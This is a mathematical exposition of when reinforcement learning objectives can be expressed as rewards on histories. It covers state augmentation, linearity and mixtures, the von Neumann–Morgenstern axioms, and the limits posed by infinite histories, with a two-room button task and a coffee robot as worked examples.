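# Linear objectives and the limits of state augmentation in reinforcement learning

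## Histories, rewards and what it means to recover an objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can on average. A designer who wants the agent to pursue a goal has to express it through the rewards. Richard Sutton conjectured that this is always possible. His "reward hypothesis" states that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions a goal must satisfy for the conjecture to hold.

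In most applications the reward depends only on the latest step, but many goals also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that should bring coffee only when somebody has asked for it should be rewarded for a delivery only if there was a request. The usual remedy is state augmentation, which means adding a record of the past to the state. This often works, but no amount of memory is enough for every goal, because even a reward computed from the complete record of a run can reproduce an objective only if the objective is linear. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide between two ways of behaving, a linear objective must value the resulting mixture at the weighted average of its values for the two. The goals of keeping variance low and of giving two people equal chances of a prize don't satisfy this condition.

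### Two rooms and four histories

An agent starts in room 1, which has a left button and a right button. Either button opens the door to room 2, which has the same two buttons. The agent presses one of them and the run ends.

The *environment* is the rule that determines the next state from everything that has happened so far. In general, this rule gives a probability for each possible next state, but here it involves no chance. A *history*, or trajectory, is the complete sequence of states and actions in one run. The rooms always come in the same order, so the two presses identify each of the four histories: LL, LR, RL and RR.

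A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action, and it may depend on the whole history so far. The policy and environment together produce a *trajectory distribution*, which gives the probability of each history. A history's probability is the product, over all its steps, of the environment's probability for the state and the policy's probability for the action. An agent that presses left with probability 0.7 in room 1 and, whatever it did there, with probability 0.5 in room 2 gives LL and LR a probability of 0.35 each and RL and RR 0.15 each.

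A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest transition: the room, the button and where the agent went next. The *return* of a history is the sum of its rewards, where later rewards may be discounted by a factor γ per step. A policy's expected return is the sum over all histories of each history's probability times its return.

Now suppose the goal is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a task of this form, with two states and two actions, to show that some goals lie beyond every Markov reward. In the two-room version the proof takes one line. Write a(L) and a(R) for the rewards of the two buttons in room 1, b(L) and b(R) for those in room 2, and G for the return. Then

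G(LR) + G(RL) = a(L) + γb(R) + a(R) + γb(L) = G(LL) + G(RR).

If LR and RL both had a higher return than LL and RR, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards or discount puts the two good histories above the two bad ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues explain in the appendix to their paper that, under a Markov reward, whether an action is best in one state cannot depend on which of the best actions the agent takes in another. They add that changing the transition rule does not help either.

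The problem is common, though the example looks contrived. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. They used a linear program to check whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, no such reward existed for some of the sets, and the share of sets that had one dropped as the acceptable policies became less alike. DeepMind (2021) describes a more natural case, in which the task is to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which can't be determined from its position alone.

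Adding one bit to the state in room 2, to record which button the agent pressed in room 1, fixes the problem with the two-room task. The reward is then 1 for pressing the other button in room 2 and 0 for everything else. The table compares the undiscounted returns under this reward with those under a plausible Markov attempt without the extra bit, which gives 1 for pressing left in room 1 and 1 for pressing right in room 2.

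| History | Value under the goal | Return, Markov attempt | Return, one remembered bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LR | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| RL | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### What counts as augmentation

The bit is an example of a general construction. The designer chooses a function φ that takes the history so far and returns some information, such as a bit, a counter or a list. The state s at each step is replaced with the pair (s, φ(history so far)). The designer then chooses a reward that depends only on the latest transition between these enlarged states. The designer fixes both φ and the reward before anyone chooses a policy, and a policy's score is its expected return.

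*Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, gave an early formal account of this idea and is the source of the coffee robot example. In their version, each enlarged state is an ordinary state with a label attached. The labels must not change the probabilities of moving between ordinary states, and the reward at each enlarged state must equal the reward the designer wanted to assign to the history that led there. For the coffee robot, a label recording whether a request is outstanding may be enough.

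The history includes the action the agent took, but not the probability with which the policy chose it. A reward that depends on that probability, or on what happened in other runs, is therefore not augmentation under this definition, however much memory is added with it.

Forms of memory differ in which rewards they can express. A reward machine is a finite automaton whose internal state changes during a run and determines which rewards the agent gets. *Reward Machines* (2020), by Toro Icarte and colleagues, notes that such a machine cannot express rewards that require counting how many times the agent has reached a state, when the count has no upper limit. Adding a counter makes these rewards expressible. Memory is strongest when φ returns the entire history, because any reward that uses a summary φ(history) can also be written as a reward on the history, by computing the summary first.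 Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for reward machines by showing that the history determines the machine's state at every step, and therefore every reward and the return.

So under any augmentation, the return assigns a number to each history, and a policy's score is the average of those numbers under its trajectory distribution. If no such average can match an objective, then no counter, automaton or reward machine can express it. Complete memory is much less attractive in practice. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent may be unable to compute a reward that needs it, and Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. A proof that an objective can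 be expressed with full memory may therefore be of little use to an engineer.

### Mixtures, and why policies need memory

A *mixture* of two policies is the trajectory distribution that results from choosing one of them at random at the start of the run, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and following it throughout. If a history has probability D₁ under the first policy and D₂ under the second, it has probability pD₁ + (1 − p)D₂ under the mixture.

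The draw sounds like an extra device, something outside the agent. It turns out that a single policy can always do without it, provided that it may consult the history. For any partial history h, let P₁(h) be the product of the probabilities that policy 1 gives to the actions in h, define P₂(h) likewise, and set

M(h) = pP₁(h) + (1 − p)P₂(h).

Now let a new policy, after h, take action a with probability M(h followed by a) / M(h). These fractions sum to one over the available actions, so they are proper probabilities. When they are multiplied along a history, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving M of the whole history. Multiplying that by the environment's probabilities gives exactly the history's probability under the mixture. (Where M(h) is zero, the mixture never reaches h, so any choice will do.) The policy's definition does not use the environment's probabilities, so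 the same policy reproduces the mixture in every environment. In effect, it averages the two original policies' action probabilities, weighting each policy by how likely it is, given the past actions, that the imaginary draw selected it.

The recipe for an even mixture of "always LR" and "always RL" is to press each button with probability one half in room 1 and then press the other one in room 2. A policy whose choice depends only on the current room cannot do this. If it presses left with probability x in room 1 and y in room 2, LL has probability xy and RR has probability (1 − x)(1 − y). Both are zero only when the policy always produces LR or always produces RL. The closest a policy that depends only on the current room can come to the mixture is to press at random in both rooms, which gives each history a probability of one quarter.

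That random policy and the true mixture press each button in each room equally often, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected return. The reward with one remembered bit gives the mixture 1 and the random policy 0.5. Subramani and colleagues note that, more generally, history-dependent policies can match in how often they make each transition in expectation and still earn different amounts from a reward machine. Their comparison of seventeen ways of specifying objectives focuses on policies that depend only on the current state, because common learning algorithms produce those. They warn that some of their positive results fail to hold when policies can use the history.

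Restricting policies to those that depend only on the current room can also make a non-linear objective look linear, because the mixtures that would reveal the difference may be unavailable. For example, the covariance between the two presses in this environment is P(LL)P(RR) − P(LR)P(RL), where P denotes probability. It is zero for every such policy, so a reward of zero everywhere reproduces it on those policies. With memory, a policy can mix "always LL" and "always RR" evenly. Each has zero covariance, so a linear objective would also give the mixture zero, but its covariance is 0.25. From here on, policies may therefore depend on the full history.

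### Value, ordering and best policy

Designers who replace an objective with a reward may hope to recover different things, and disagreements about what reward can express sometimes come down to this difference.

The strictest form of recovery, recovering the objective's *value*, requires every policy's expected return to equal the number that the objective assigns to it. The bit of memory achieves this in the two-room example, where a policy's expected return is its probability of pressing different buttons.

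Often a reward only needs to recover the *ordering* of policies, so that one policy has at least as high an expected return as another exactly when the objective ranks it at least as high. Suppose the objective is the square of the probability of pressing different buttons. "Always LR" scores 1 and "always LL" scores 0. An even mixture of the two presses different buttons with probability 0.5, so it scores 0.25. No reward on histories has this objective as its expected return, because the mixture's expected return would be the average of the two scores, 0.5. But squaring preserves the order of probabilities, so the one-bit reward still ranks all policies correctly. An ordering is recoverable whenever some linear objective ranks the policies in the same way, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of decision theory gives the conditions under which one exists.

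A designer might also settle for recovering the *best policy* in one known environment. The Markov attempt in the table does this, since its optimum, "always LR", satisfies the goal completely. But it ranks RL last, below both failures, even though RL satisfies the goal equally well. If the left button in room 1 jams, the agent has to choose between RL and RR, and RR, which fails the goal, earns more reward. In a related result, Abel and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express some tasks in each of several environments separately, even though no single reward works in all of them.

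Recovering a best policy is also too easy to be informative. If the best policy is deterministic, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it and 0 for every other action, which makes it optimal whatever the original objective was. But the designer must already know the policy to write this reward. Bowling and colleagues raise a similar worry about defining goals by the behaviour they call for, since pursuing the goal then only means executing a policy that somebody has already found. The method also fails when only a randomised policy is best. Under any reward, that policy's expected return is an average over the deterministic policies it randomises between, so at least one of them does as well or better, and no reward can make the randomised policy the only optimal one.

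Subramani and colleagues use policy orderings as their measure because training often stops short of an optimal policy. A reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to give a useful training signal than one that correctly identifies only the optimal ones. The claim that no memory recovers a non-linear objective is also about values and orderings. It holds for values without qualification, but it applies to orderings only when no linear objective ranks the policies in the same way. The claim does not rule out that a designer who already knows what the agent should do in a particular environment could write a reward that produces the right behaviour there.

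## How a linear objective becomes a reward on histories

Suppose that every run ends after a fixed number of steps and that there are finitely many states and actions, so that only finitely many histories are possible. Let J be an objective that gives a number J(D) to every probability distribution D over these histories. In symbols, J is linear when

J(pD₁ + (1 − p)D₂) = pJ(D₁) + (1 − p)J(D₂)

for all distributions D₁ and D₂ and every p between 0 and 1. The linear objectives turn out to be exactly the expected values of functions on histories.

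To prove this, let u(h) be the value of J when history h is certain. Suppose a distribution D over the two-room histories gives LL probability ½ and LR and RL probability ¼ each. Then D is an even mixture of LL with certainty and a second distribution, which is an even mixture of LR and RL. Applying linearity twice gives J(D) = ½u(LL) + ¼u(LR) + ¼u(RL), which is the expected value of u under D.

The same method works for any D. If D gives some history h a probability q strictly between 0 and 1, then D is a mixture of "certainly h", with weight q, and the distribution obtained by ruling out h and rescaling the other probabilities. That distribution involves one fewer history, so repeating the step finitely many times leaves only distributions that each make a single history certain. J(D) is therefore the sum over all histories of D(h)u(h).

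Conversely, every function u on histories gives a linear objective. Under a mixture, the expected value of u is the sum over histories h of [pD₁(h) + (1 − p)D₂(h)]u(h), which equals p times the expected value under D₁ plus 1 − p times the expected value under D₂.

When the environment involves chance, the agent may be unable to make a history h certain. If a fair coin is flipped before the agent acts, no policy can give any history a probability above one half, so an objective that only ranks achievable distributions has no value for "certainly h". A suitable u still exists, because mixtures of achievable distributions are achievable, and a linear function on such a set always has the form c plus the sum of w(h)D(h), for some constant c and weights w. Since the probabilities add up to one, setting u(h) = c + w(h) makes the expected value of u equal to the objective. But u is no longer unique.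 In the coin example, adding 1 to u for every history that starts with heads and subtracting 1 for every history that starts with tails changes no policy's expected value.

When a designer has only an ordering of distributions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee that some u represents it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to finite trajectories and note that it gives u little structure. Each history gets its own number, and two histories that share most of their steps can get very different numbers. In their example, an agent reaches a state by one of two routes and then chooses between two exits. The axioms allow it to prefer one exit after the first route and the other after the second, and in that case its best policy has to depend on the route it took.

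### From one number per history to a reward at each step

The function u scores a whole run, but a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward after every step. Bowling and colleagues bridge the gap by paying the agent the change in u. If the transition t follows the history h, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

This requires a value of u for unfinished histories too. Bowling and colleagues have these values because their preferences cover histories of every length. If the objective concerns only complete runs, the designer can choose the values of unfinished histories freely and set u to 0 for the empty history. Write h₀ for the empty history and hₖ for the first k steps of a run of n steps. The rewards then add up to

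[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ).

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last value. The return of each history is therefore u, and each policy's expected return is J, which completes the proof for finite histories.

In the two-room task, u is 1 for LR and RL and 0 for LL and RR. Setting u to 0 after the first press reproduces the one-bit reward from the previous section. Setting it to ½ instead gives the agent a reward of ½ for pressing either button in room 1, then another ½ for pressing the other button in room 2, or −½ for pressing the same one. Both choices give the same returns, because the values of unfinished histories affect when the reward arrives, not its total.

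If the agent discounts later rewards by γ per step, the designer can cancel the discount by dividing the reward by γᵏ after k steps. The history determines k, so this is still augmentation. But the rewards may have to become very large. With γ = 0.9, a change in u after 100 steps needs a reward about 38,000 times its size.

### The square root of a total

Suppose a run has two steps, each of which pays 4 or 0, and the objective is the expected square root of the total payment. A reward that depends only on the step and its payment cannot reproduce this objective. As in the two-room task, such a reward would give "4 then 4" and "0 then 0" the same combined return as "4 then 0" and "0 then 4". The objective requires the first pair to sum to √8 + 0 ≈ 2.83 and the second to 2 + 2 = 4.

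The agent needs to remember only the running total, w. If u(h) = √w, the reward for a payment x is √(w + x) − √w. The first payment of 4 earns a reward of √4 − √0 = 2, and the second earns √8 − √4, or about 0.83.

| Payments | Total payment | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, then 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, then 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
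| 4, then 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 2.83 |

The memory can also change what the agent should do. Suppose the second step offers a choice between a guaranteed payment of 1 and a 40% chance of 4. If the first step paid nothing, the guaranteed payment earns a reward of 1 and the gamble earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. If the first step paid 4, the guaranteed payment earns only √5 − 2, about 0.24, and the gamble earns 0.4 × 0.83, about 0.33, on average. So the agent should gamble only if the first step paid 4, and it must remember the first payment to do that.

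*AETDICE* (2026) uses this construction for agents that receive several kinds of reward and learn from a fixed dataset. It adds the running total of each kind of reward and the step number to the state. The new reward for each action is the change it makes to a function F of the totals, and these changes add up to F of the final totals.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers other functions of the sequence of rewards. It adds to the state whatever information about past rewards the objective requires, with a rule for updating that information at each step. This produces an ordinary decision process, so standard algorithms keep their guarantees, and its optimal policy is also optimal for the original objective. If the objective is the largest single payment in a run, for example, the agent only has to remember the largest payment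 so far, and its reward is the amount by which a new payment exceeds that maximum. For the median payment, the agent has to keep a tally that grows with the length of the run. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the extra information to stay the same size, and finds that a small, constant amount is enough for each of the objectives it considers.

### Functions inside and outside the expectation

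This example takes the square root of each run's total payment and then averages the results. Taking the square root of the average payment instead gives a different objective. For a return G and a function f, the first objective is E[f(G)] and the second is f(E[G]). Researchers who work with several rewards call the first "expected scalarised returns" and the second "scalarised expected returns".

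One policy always collects exactly one payment of 4. Another collects either two payments of 4 or none, with equal probability. The expected total E[G] is 4 for both policies, so √E[G] is 2 for both. But E[√G] is 2 for the first policy and about 1.41 for the second.

An inner function always gives a linear objective, because f(G) is a number attached to each history, but an outer function usually doesn't. With an outer square root, for example, "always collect both" scores √8 = 2.83 and "never collect anything" scores 0. An even mixture of the two has an expected total of 4 and scores 2, whereas a linear objective would give it the average of the two scores, 1.41. As with the squared probability in the previous section, a linear objective can't reproduce these values but can reproduce their ordering, so a designer who needs only the ordering can use the payments themselves as rewards.

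The ordering is lost when f goes up and then down, or has a flat stretch followed by a step. Subramani and colleagues use a threshold, with f(x) = 1 if x is at least 0.5 and f(x) = 0 otherwise. If G is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the agent should succeed at least half the time, and succeeding more often adds no value. Suppose there is one successful history, S, and one failed history, F. A reward u on histories gives a policy with success probability q the value qu(S) + (1 − q)u(F). Under the objective, q = 1 and q = 0.5 are equally good, so a reward that preserves the ordering must have u(S) = u(F). But that reward also makes q = 0.4 equally good, although it is worse under the objective.

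An outer function can also work for deterministic policies but fail for mixtures of them. Subramani and colleagues show that the absolute value of the expected return captures a goal much like "press different buttons" for deterministic policies. In a version of this for the two-room task, left earns −1 and right earns 1 in room 1, and the rewards are swapped in room 2. Without discounting, LR has a return of −2, RL has a return of 2, and LL and RR have returns of 0. So |E[G]| is 2 for "always LR" and "always RL" and 0 for "always LL" and "always RR". For an even mixture of LR and RL, however, the returns cancel and |E[G]| is 0, even though every run satisfies the goal. Taking the absolute value inside the expectation fixes this. |G| is 2 when the buttons differ and 0 when they match, so half of E[|G|] is the probability of pressing different buttons.

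### How much an inner function can express

Subramani and colleagues prove that inner functions of a Markov return can produce every ordering of policies that arbitrary functions on histories can. This is surprising because a Markov return is a single number and, as the previous section showed, Markov rewards are limited. The proof works by making the return encode the whole history.

Suppose that in room 1 of the two-room task, left earns 0 and right earns 1, while in room 2, left earns 2 and right earns 3. With a discount factor of 0.1, the returns of LL, LR, RL and RR are 0.2, 0.3, 1.2 and 1.3. These are all different, so each return identifies its history, and f can express the goal by mapping 0.3 and 1.2 to 1 and the other two returns to 0.

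The same code works for infinite histories. Suppose there are k possible transitions, with rewards 0, 1, …, k − 1. At the step where two histories first differ, their rewards differ by at least 1. Discounted to that step, all later differences add up to at most γ(k − 1)/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 whenever γ is less than 1/k. Later rewards therefore can't cancel the first difference, so no two histories have the same return. Given any function u on histories, the designer can define f as the rule that decodes the history from the return and applies u to it.

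The result depends on allowing f to be any function. In the example, f rises, stays level and then falls. If f had to be increasing, it would preserve the order of the Markov returns, and the two-room goal still could not be expressed.

The code also needs unlimited precision. With γ = 0.1, each further step takes up another decimal place, and a standard floating-point number has about sixteen. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that computers cannot distinguish arbitrarily close returns, and that large environments require a very small discount factor. They suggest repeating their comparison with limits on precision, or with functions that must be continuous, monotonic or computable. They also say that in many practical settings, arbitrary functions on histories should count as strictly more expressive than inner functions of a single return. The theorem is better understood as a way to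 store the complete history in a real number than as proof that an agent can manage without memory.

### Histories that never end

Many tasks have no last step, so their histories are infinite sequences. A policy that chooses at random at every step gives each history probability zero. The earlier proof removed one history of positive probability at a time, so it does not apply to such a policy.

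Linearity alone is no longer enough to make J the expected value of a function u on histories. For example, let J(D) be the total probability that D gives to histories that each have positive probability under D. This J is linear. It is 1 whenever a single history is certain, so u would have to be 1 on every history, and every policy would have an expected value of 1. But J is 0 for the policy that always chooses at random, because each individual history then has probability 0.

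A continuity condition rules out such cases. Call two distributions over histories close if they give nearly the same probability to every beginning of a history up to some large length. If J is linear, is defined for all distributions over histories, and gives nearly equal values to sufficiently close distributions, then J is the expected value of a continuous function u. Continuity here means that u gives nearly equal values to histories that share a long enough beginning.

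The proof reduces the problem to the finite case. It groups the infinite histories by their first n steps, picks one representative from each group, and gives it the whole group's probability under D. Only finitely many histories have positive probability in this approximation of D, so its J-value is the expected value of u. As n grows, the approximations get closer to D. Their J-values approach J(D), by continuity, and their expected values of u approach the expected value of u under D, so J(D) equals that expected value.

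The representatives also determine the step rewards. Each unfinished history gets the value of u at its representative, and the reward for a step is the change in this value. These differences telescope as before, and the running total approaches u up to a constant, which the first reward can absorb.

Discounting imposes a stricter condition. If every reward lies between −R and R, two histories that share their first n steps have returns that differ by at most 2Rγⁿ/(1 − γ), because only the later rewards can differ. This holds even if rewards depend on the complete past. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, histories that agree for 100 steps have returns within about 0.0005 of each other. Conversely, if u changes by at most a constant times γⁿ between histories that share n steps, the telescoping rewards remain bounded when divided by γᵏ. If distant events affect u more than this, the designer needs a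 weaker discount, no discount, or unbounded rewards.

### Visiting a state infinitely often

Some natural goals fail the continuity condition so badly that no system of rewards can express them. Suppose an agent can move to state a or state b at every step and should visit state a infinitely often, like a robot that must keep returning to a charging station. The objective is the probability of success. It is linear, since a mixture's probability of success is the weighted average of its parts' probabilities. It is also the expected value of a function on histories, the indicator v, which is 1 if the history visits state a infinitely often and 0 otherwise.

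But v is not continuous at any history, because the first n steps never narrow down its value, however large n is. After those steps, the agent can visit a forever, which makes v equal to 1, or b forever, which makes v equal to 0.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some rewards based on the history so far add up to v on every history. Let the agent visit a repeatedly until its total reward exceeds ⅔, which must happen because visiting a forever would be a success. Then let it stay at b until the total falls below ⅓, which must happen because staying at b forever would be a failure. Let the agent alternate between these two steps forever. The resulting history visits a infinitely often, so the total should approach 1, but it rises above ⅔ and falls below ⅓ infinitely often and so does not converge.

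The argument holds even with complete memory and rewards of any size. It is a special case of a theorem by René-Louis Baire, which says that on a space like that of infinite histories, if a sequence of continuous functions converges at every point, the limit must be continuous at some points. The total reward after n steps depends only on those n steps, so it is a continuous function of the history. These totals therefore cannot converge at every history to a function that is continuous nowhere.

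The problem remains if the reward only has to order policies correctly. The agent controls every move here, so a deterministic policy produces a single history. A reward that ordered policies correctly would have to give all successful histories the same return and all failures the same lower return. Rescaling those two returns to 1 and 0 would produce rewards that add up to v, which is impossible.

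Some constructions come close, but each lacks something a reward is supposed to have. For one known policy in one known environment, the designer could set u to the probability of eventual success given the history so far, which converges to v with probability one. But the probabilities depend on the policy, so the designer can't fix the reward before knowing the policy. The designer could instead give a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters a and −1 whenever it leaves. The running total is then 1 in a and 0 in b, and the highest value to which it keeps returning is exactly v. But an agent scored by that highest value is no longer maximising a sum. An inner function f could also decode the history from a discounted return, as in the theorem by Subramani and colleagues, but this requires the exact return of the whole infinite run.

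Formal accounts of the reward hypothesis deal with infinite runs in different ways. Bowling and colleagues define preferences only over finite histories and prefer one policy to another if it does at least as well at every length beyond some point. Two policies that keep overtaking each other therefore have no ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its beginnings, which they note may not exist. By Baire's theorem, no choice of utilities for the beginnings makes this limit equal to v.

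### Comparison with linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing sequences of events, with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is true or false of each infinite history, and the objective is to maximise the probability that it is true. For example, "visit *a* infinitely often" is written "always eventually *a*". All these objectives are linear, but rewards can express only some of them.

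Subramani and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a simpler formula, "never reach the trap". Their environment has a safe state, where the agent can stay or leave, and a trap it can't escape. A policy that always stays in the safe state satisfies the formula with probability 1. A policy that leaves with any fixed positive probability at each step eventually reaches the trap with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. The policy's value therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of leaving reaches zero. Subramani and colleagues show that the long-run average reward can jump in the same way.

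Under a discounted reward machine, by contrast, the expected return changes continuously with α. A tiny α hardly affects what happens over any fixed number of steps, and discounting makes the later steps add little to the return. For example, if the agent receives 1 for each step that it begins in the safe state and γ is 0.99, its expected return is about 50 for α = 0.01, 91 for α = 0.001 and 99 for α = 0.0001, approaching the 100 that it receives if it never leaves. Under the formula, all positive values of α are equally bad. If they all had the same expected return under a reward machine, α = 0 would have that return too, by continuity, so staying for ever would be no better than leaving immediately.

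Remembering the complete history would not remove this obstacle. The histories in which the agent leaves after 10, 100 or 1,000 steps share longer and longer beginnings with the history in which it stays, so under bounded discounted rewards their returns approach the return for staying. If all the failures have equal returns, staying must have the same return. Dropping the discount solves this problem without any memory, although it is not enough for "visit a infinitely often". With a reward of −1 for entering the trap and 0 otherwise, every failure has a total of −1 and staying forever has a total of 0, so policies are ranked by their probability of never reaching the trap.

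| Goal | Histories at which the indicator is continuous | Expressible with bounded, discounted rewards | Expressible with undiscounted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a within ten steps | All | Yes | Yes |
| Never reach the trap | Only those that reach the trap | No | Yes |
| Visit a infinitely often | None | No | No |

Temporal logic also cannot express some objectives. Subramani and colleagues consider an environment with one state and three actions, in which each of three policies always repeats a different action. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the actions rank the policies strictly from best to worst. A temporal logic formula cannot produce this ranking, because each policy has only one history and the formula is either true or false of it, which gives only two values for three policies.

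Continuity also affects whether an agent can learn an objective from experience. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that for every uniformly continuous objective, a finite amount of data is enough to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a fixed number of steps that determines every history's value to within that tolerance. The paper also notes that earlier work found some discontinuous objectives unlearnable in this sense. The trap shows why continuity matters, because an agent that has stayed safe for a million steps may still have a small positive α, and then its probability of satisfying the formula is zero.

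## The independence axiom and how to test an objective against it

A designer can often tell which of two behaviors is better without being able to assign a number to either. These comparisons give an ordering of trajectory distributions. A reward can express that ordering only if some function u on histories has an expected value that ranks the distributions in the same order. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists exactly when the ordering satisfies four conditions. When no amount of added memory lets a reward express the ordering, the ordering usually violates the condition called independence.

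### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that distribution A is at least as good as distribution B, A ≻ B means that A is strictly better, and A ~ B means that the two are equally good. The axioms apply to all distributions A, B and C over a finite set of histories.

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
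- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1.

Bowling and colleagues point out that completeness allows somebody to like an apple and a banana equally, but not to have no view on how the two compare. An objective that assigns a real number to every distribution always satisfies completeness and transitivity, because the ordering of real numbers does, so it can violate only independence and continuity.

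Continuity means that a break-even probability always exists, so no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. This differs from the continuity condition for infinite histories, which concerns histories with long shared beginnings.

To explain independence, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If it shows heads, the result is C regardless of the choice, and if it shows tails, the result is whichever of A or B was chosen. The choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so someone who prefers A to B should choose A before seeing the coin.

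By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an ordering satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on histories such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B.

### Proof of the theorem

The proof builds u by comparing every history with gambles between the best history and the worst. Completeness and transitivity imply that some history b is at least as good as all the others and some history w is at least as bad as all the others. If b ~ w, all histories are equally good. Independence then implies that all distributions are equally good, so a constant u represents the ordering.

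Otherwise b ≻ w. Let [p] be the gamble that gives b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p. Independence implies that a higher chance of b is always better. Mixing both sides of b ≻ w with w gives [p] ≻ w for every positive p. If 0 < q < p, then [q] is a mixture of [p], with weight q/p, and w, with weight 1 − q/p. By independence, replacing w with [p] improves this mixture, and the result is [p]. So [p] ≻ [q].

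Every history h lies between b and w, so by continuity h ~ [p] for some p. This p is unique because a higher chance of b would be strictly better. Let u(h) be this p, so that u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

In any distribution D, we can replace each history h with the equally good gamble [u(h)]. By independence, each replacement leaves the whole mixture equally good. After all the replacements, only b and w remain, and the probability of b is the sum of D(h)u(h) over all histories. This sum is the expected value of u under D, which we write as U(D), so D ~ [U(D)].

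For any two distributions D and D′, transitivity implies that D ≽ D′ exactly when [U(D)] ≽ [U(D′)]. Since a higher chance of b is better, that happens exactly when U(D) ≥ U(D′).

Suppose a robot can deliver coffee on time, deliver it late or spill it. Suppose also that late coffee is as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee on time and a 30% chance of a spill. Then u is 1 for coffee on time, 0.7 for late coffee and 0 for a spill. A policy that produces these outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, so it is as good as a 55% chance of coffee on time and a 45% chance of a spill.

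Conversely, every expected value satisfies the axioms. Mixing two distributions with the same C multiplies the difference between their expected values by p, which can't change its sign. As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected value of a mixture moves steadily from one distribution's expected value to the other's, passing through every value between them.

Any two numbers could replace 0 and 1 for the extremes, as long as the best history gets the higher one, so u is unique up to multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant. If chance in the environment prevents the agent from making any single history certain, we can use the best and worst deterministic policies in place of b and w and calibrate each achievable distribution against them directly.

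### A picture of independence

Every distribution over the three histories (coffee on time, late coffee and a spill) can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for one history having probability 1, and a point lies closer to a corner when that history is more probable. The mixtures of two distributions lie on the line segment between their points.

If A and B are equally good (A ~ B), independence implies that every mixture of them is equally good too, so the line between them is an indifference line. Mixing both with a third distribution C moves the two points the same fraction of the way towards C. The line between the new points is shorter but has the same direction, and by independence it is also an indifference line. So the indifference lines are straight and parallel.

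The direction of these lines depends on the rate at which the designer trades one outcome for another. In the coffee example, moving one percentage point of probability from late coffee to spills lowers the value by 0.7 points, and moving one from late coffee to coffee on time raises it by 0.3. Each extra point of spills therefore needs about 2.3 extra points of coffee on time to offset it. This rate is the same everywhere in the triangle. An ordering that breaks independence may have curved lines, lines that fan out, or a whole region of equally good points.

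The picture shows the ordering but not the numbers attached to the lines, so relabelling the lines with a strictly increasing function leaves the ordering the same. Squaring the probability of pressing different buttons is one example. Another is minimising the expected number of runs until the first success. If each run succeeds with probability q, that number is 1/q, which is not linear in q but falls whenever q rises, so a reward of 1 for each success ranks policies correctly.

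### What memory replaces

The four axioms concern complete histories and don't constrain how preferences at one step relate to preferences at another, so representing preferences with a Markov reward requires an additional condition that does.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom that they call memorylessness. If two continuations A and B start from the same state, then A ≽ B exactly when "τ, then A" ≽ "τ, then B", for every past τ that leads to that state. Adding a transition t in front of each continuation therefore leaves their order unchanged. Because u is unique up to a positive multiplier and a constant, the utilities with and without t must be related by

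u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where m(t) is positive. Each transition needs only two numbers, a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) on everything that follows.

An ordinary sum of rewards requires every multiplier to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain this from a stronger axiom, additivity, which they admit is difficult to interpret. Bowling and colleagues have an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Suppose the agent will experience either history A or history B, each with probability one half, and a transition t must go in front of one of them. The designer must not care which. In terms of u, this means

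½u(t, then A) + ½u(B) = ½u(t, then B) + ½u(A),

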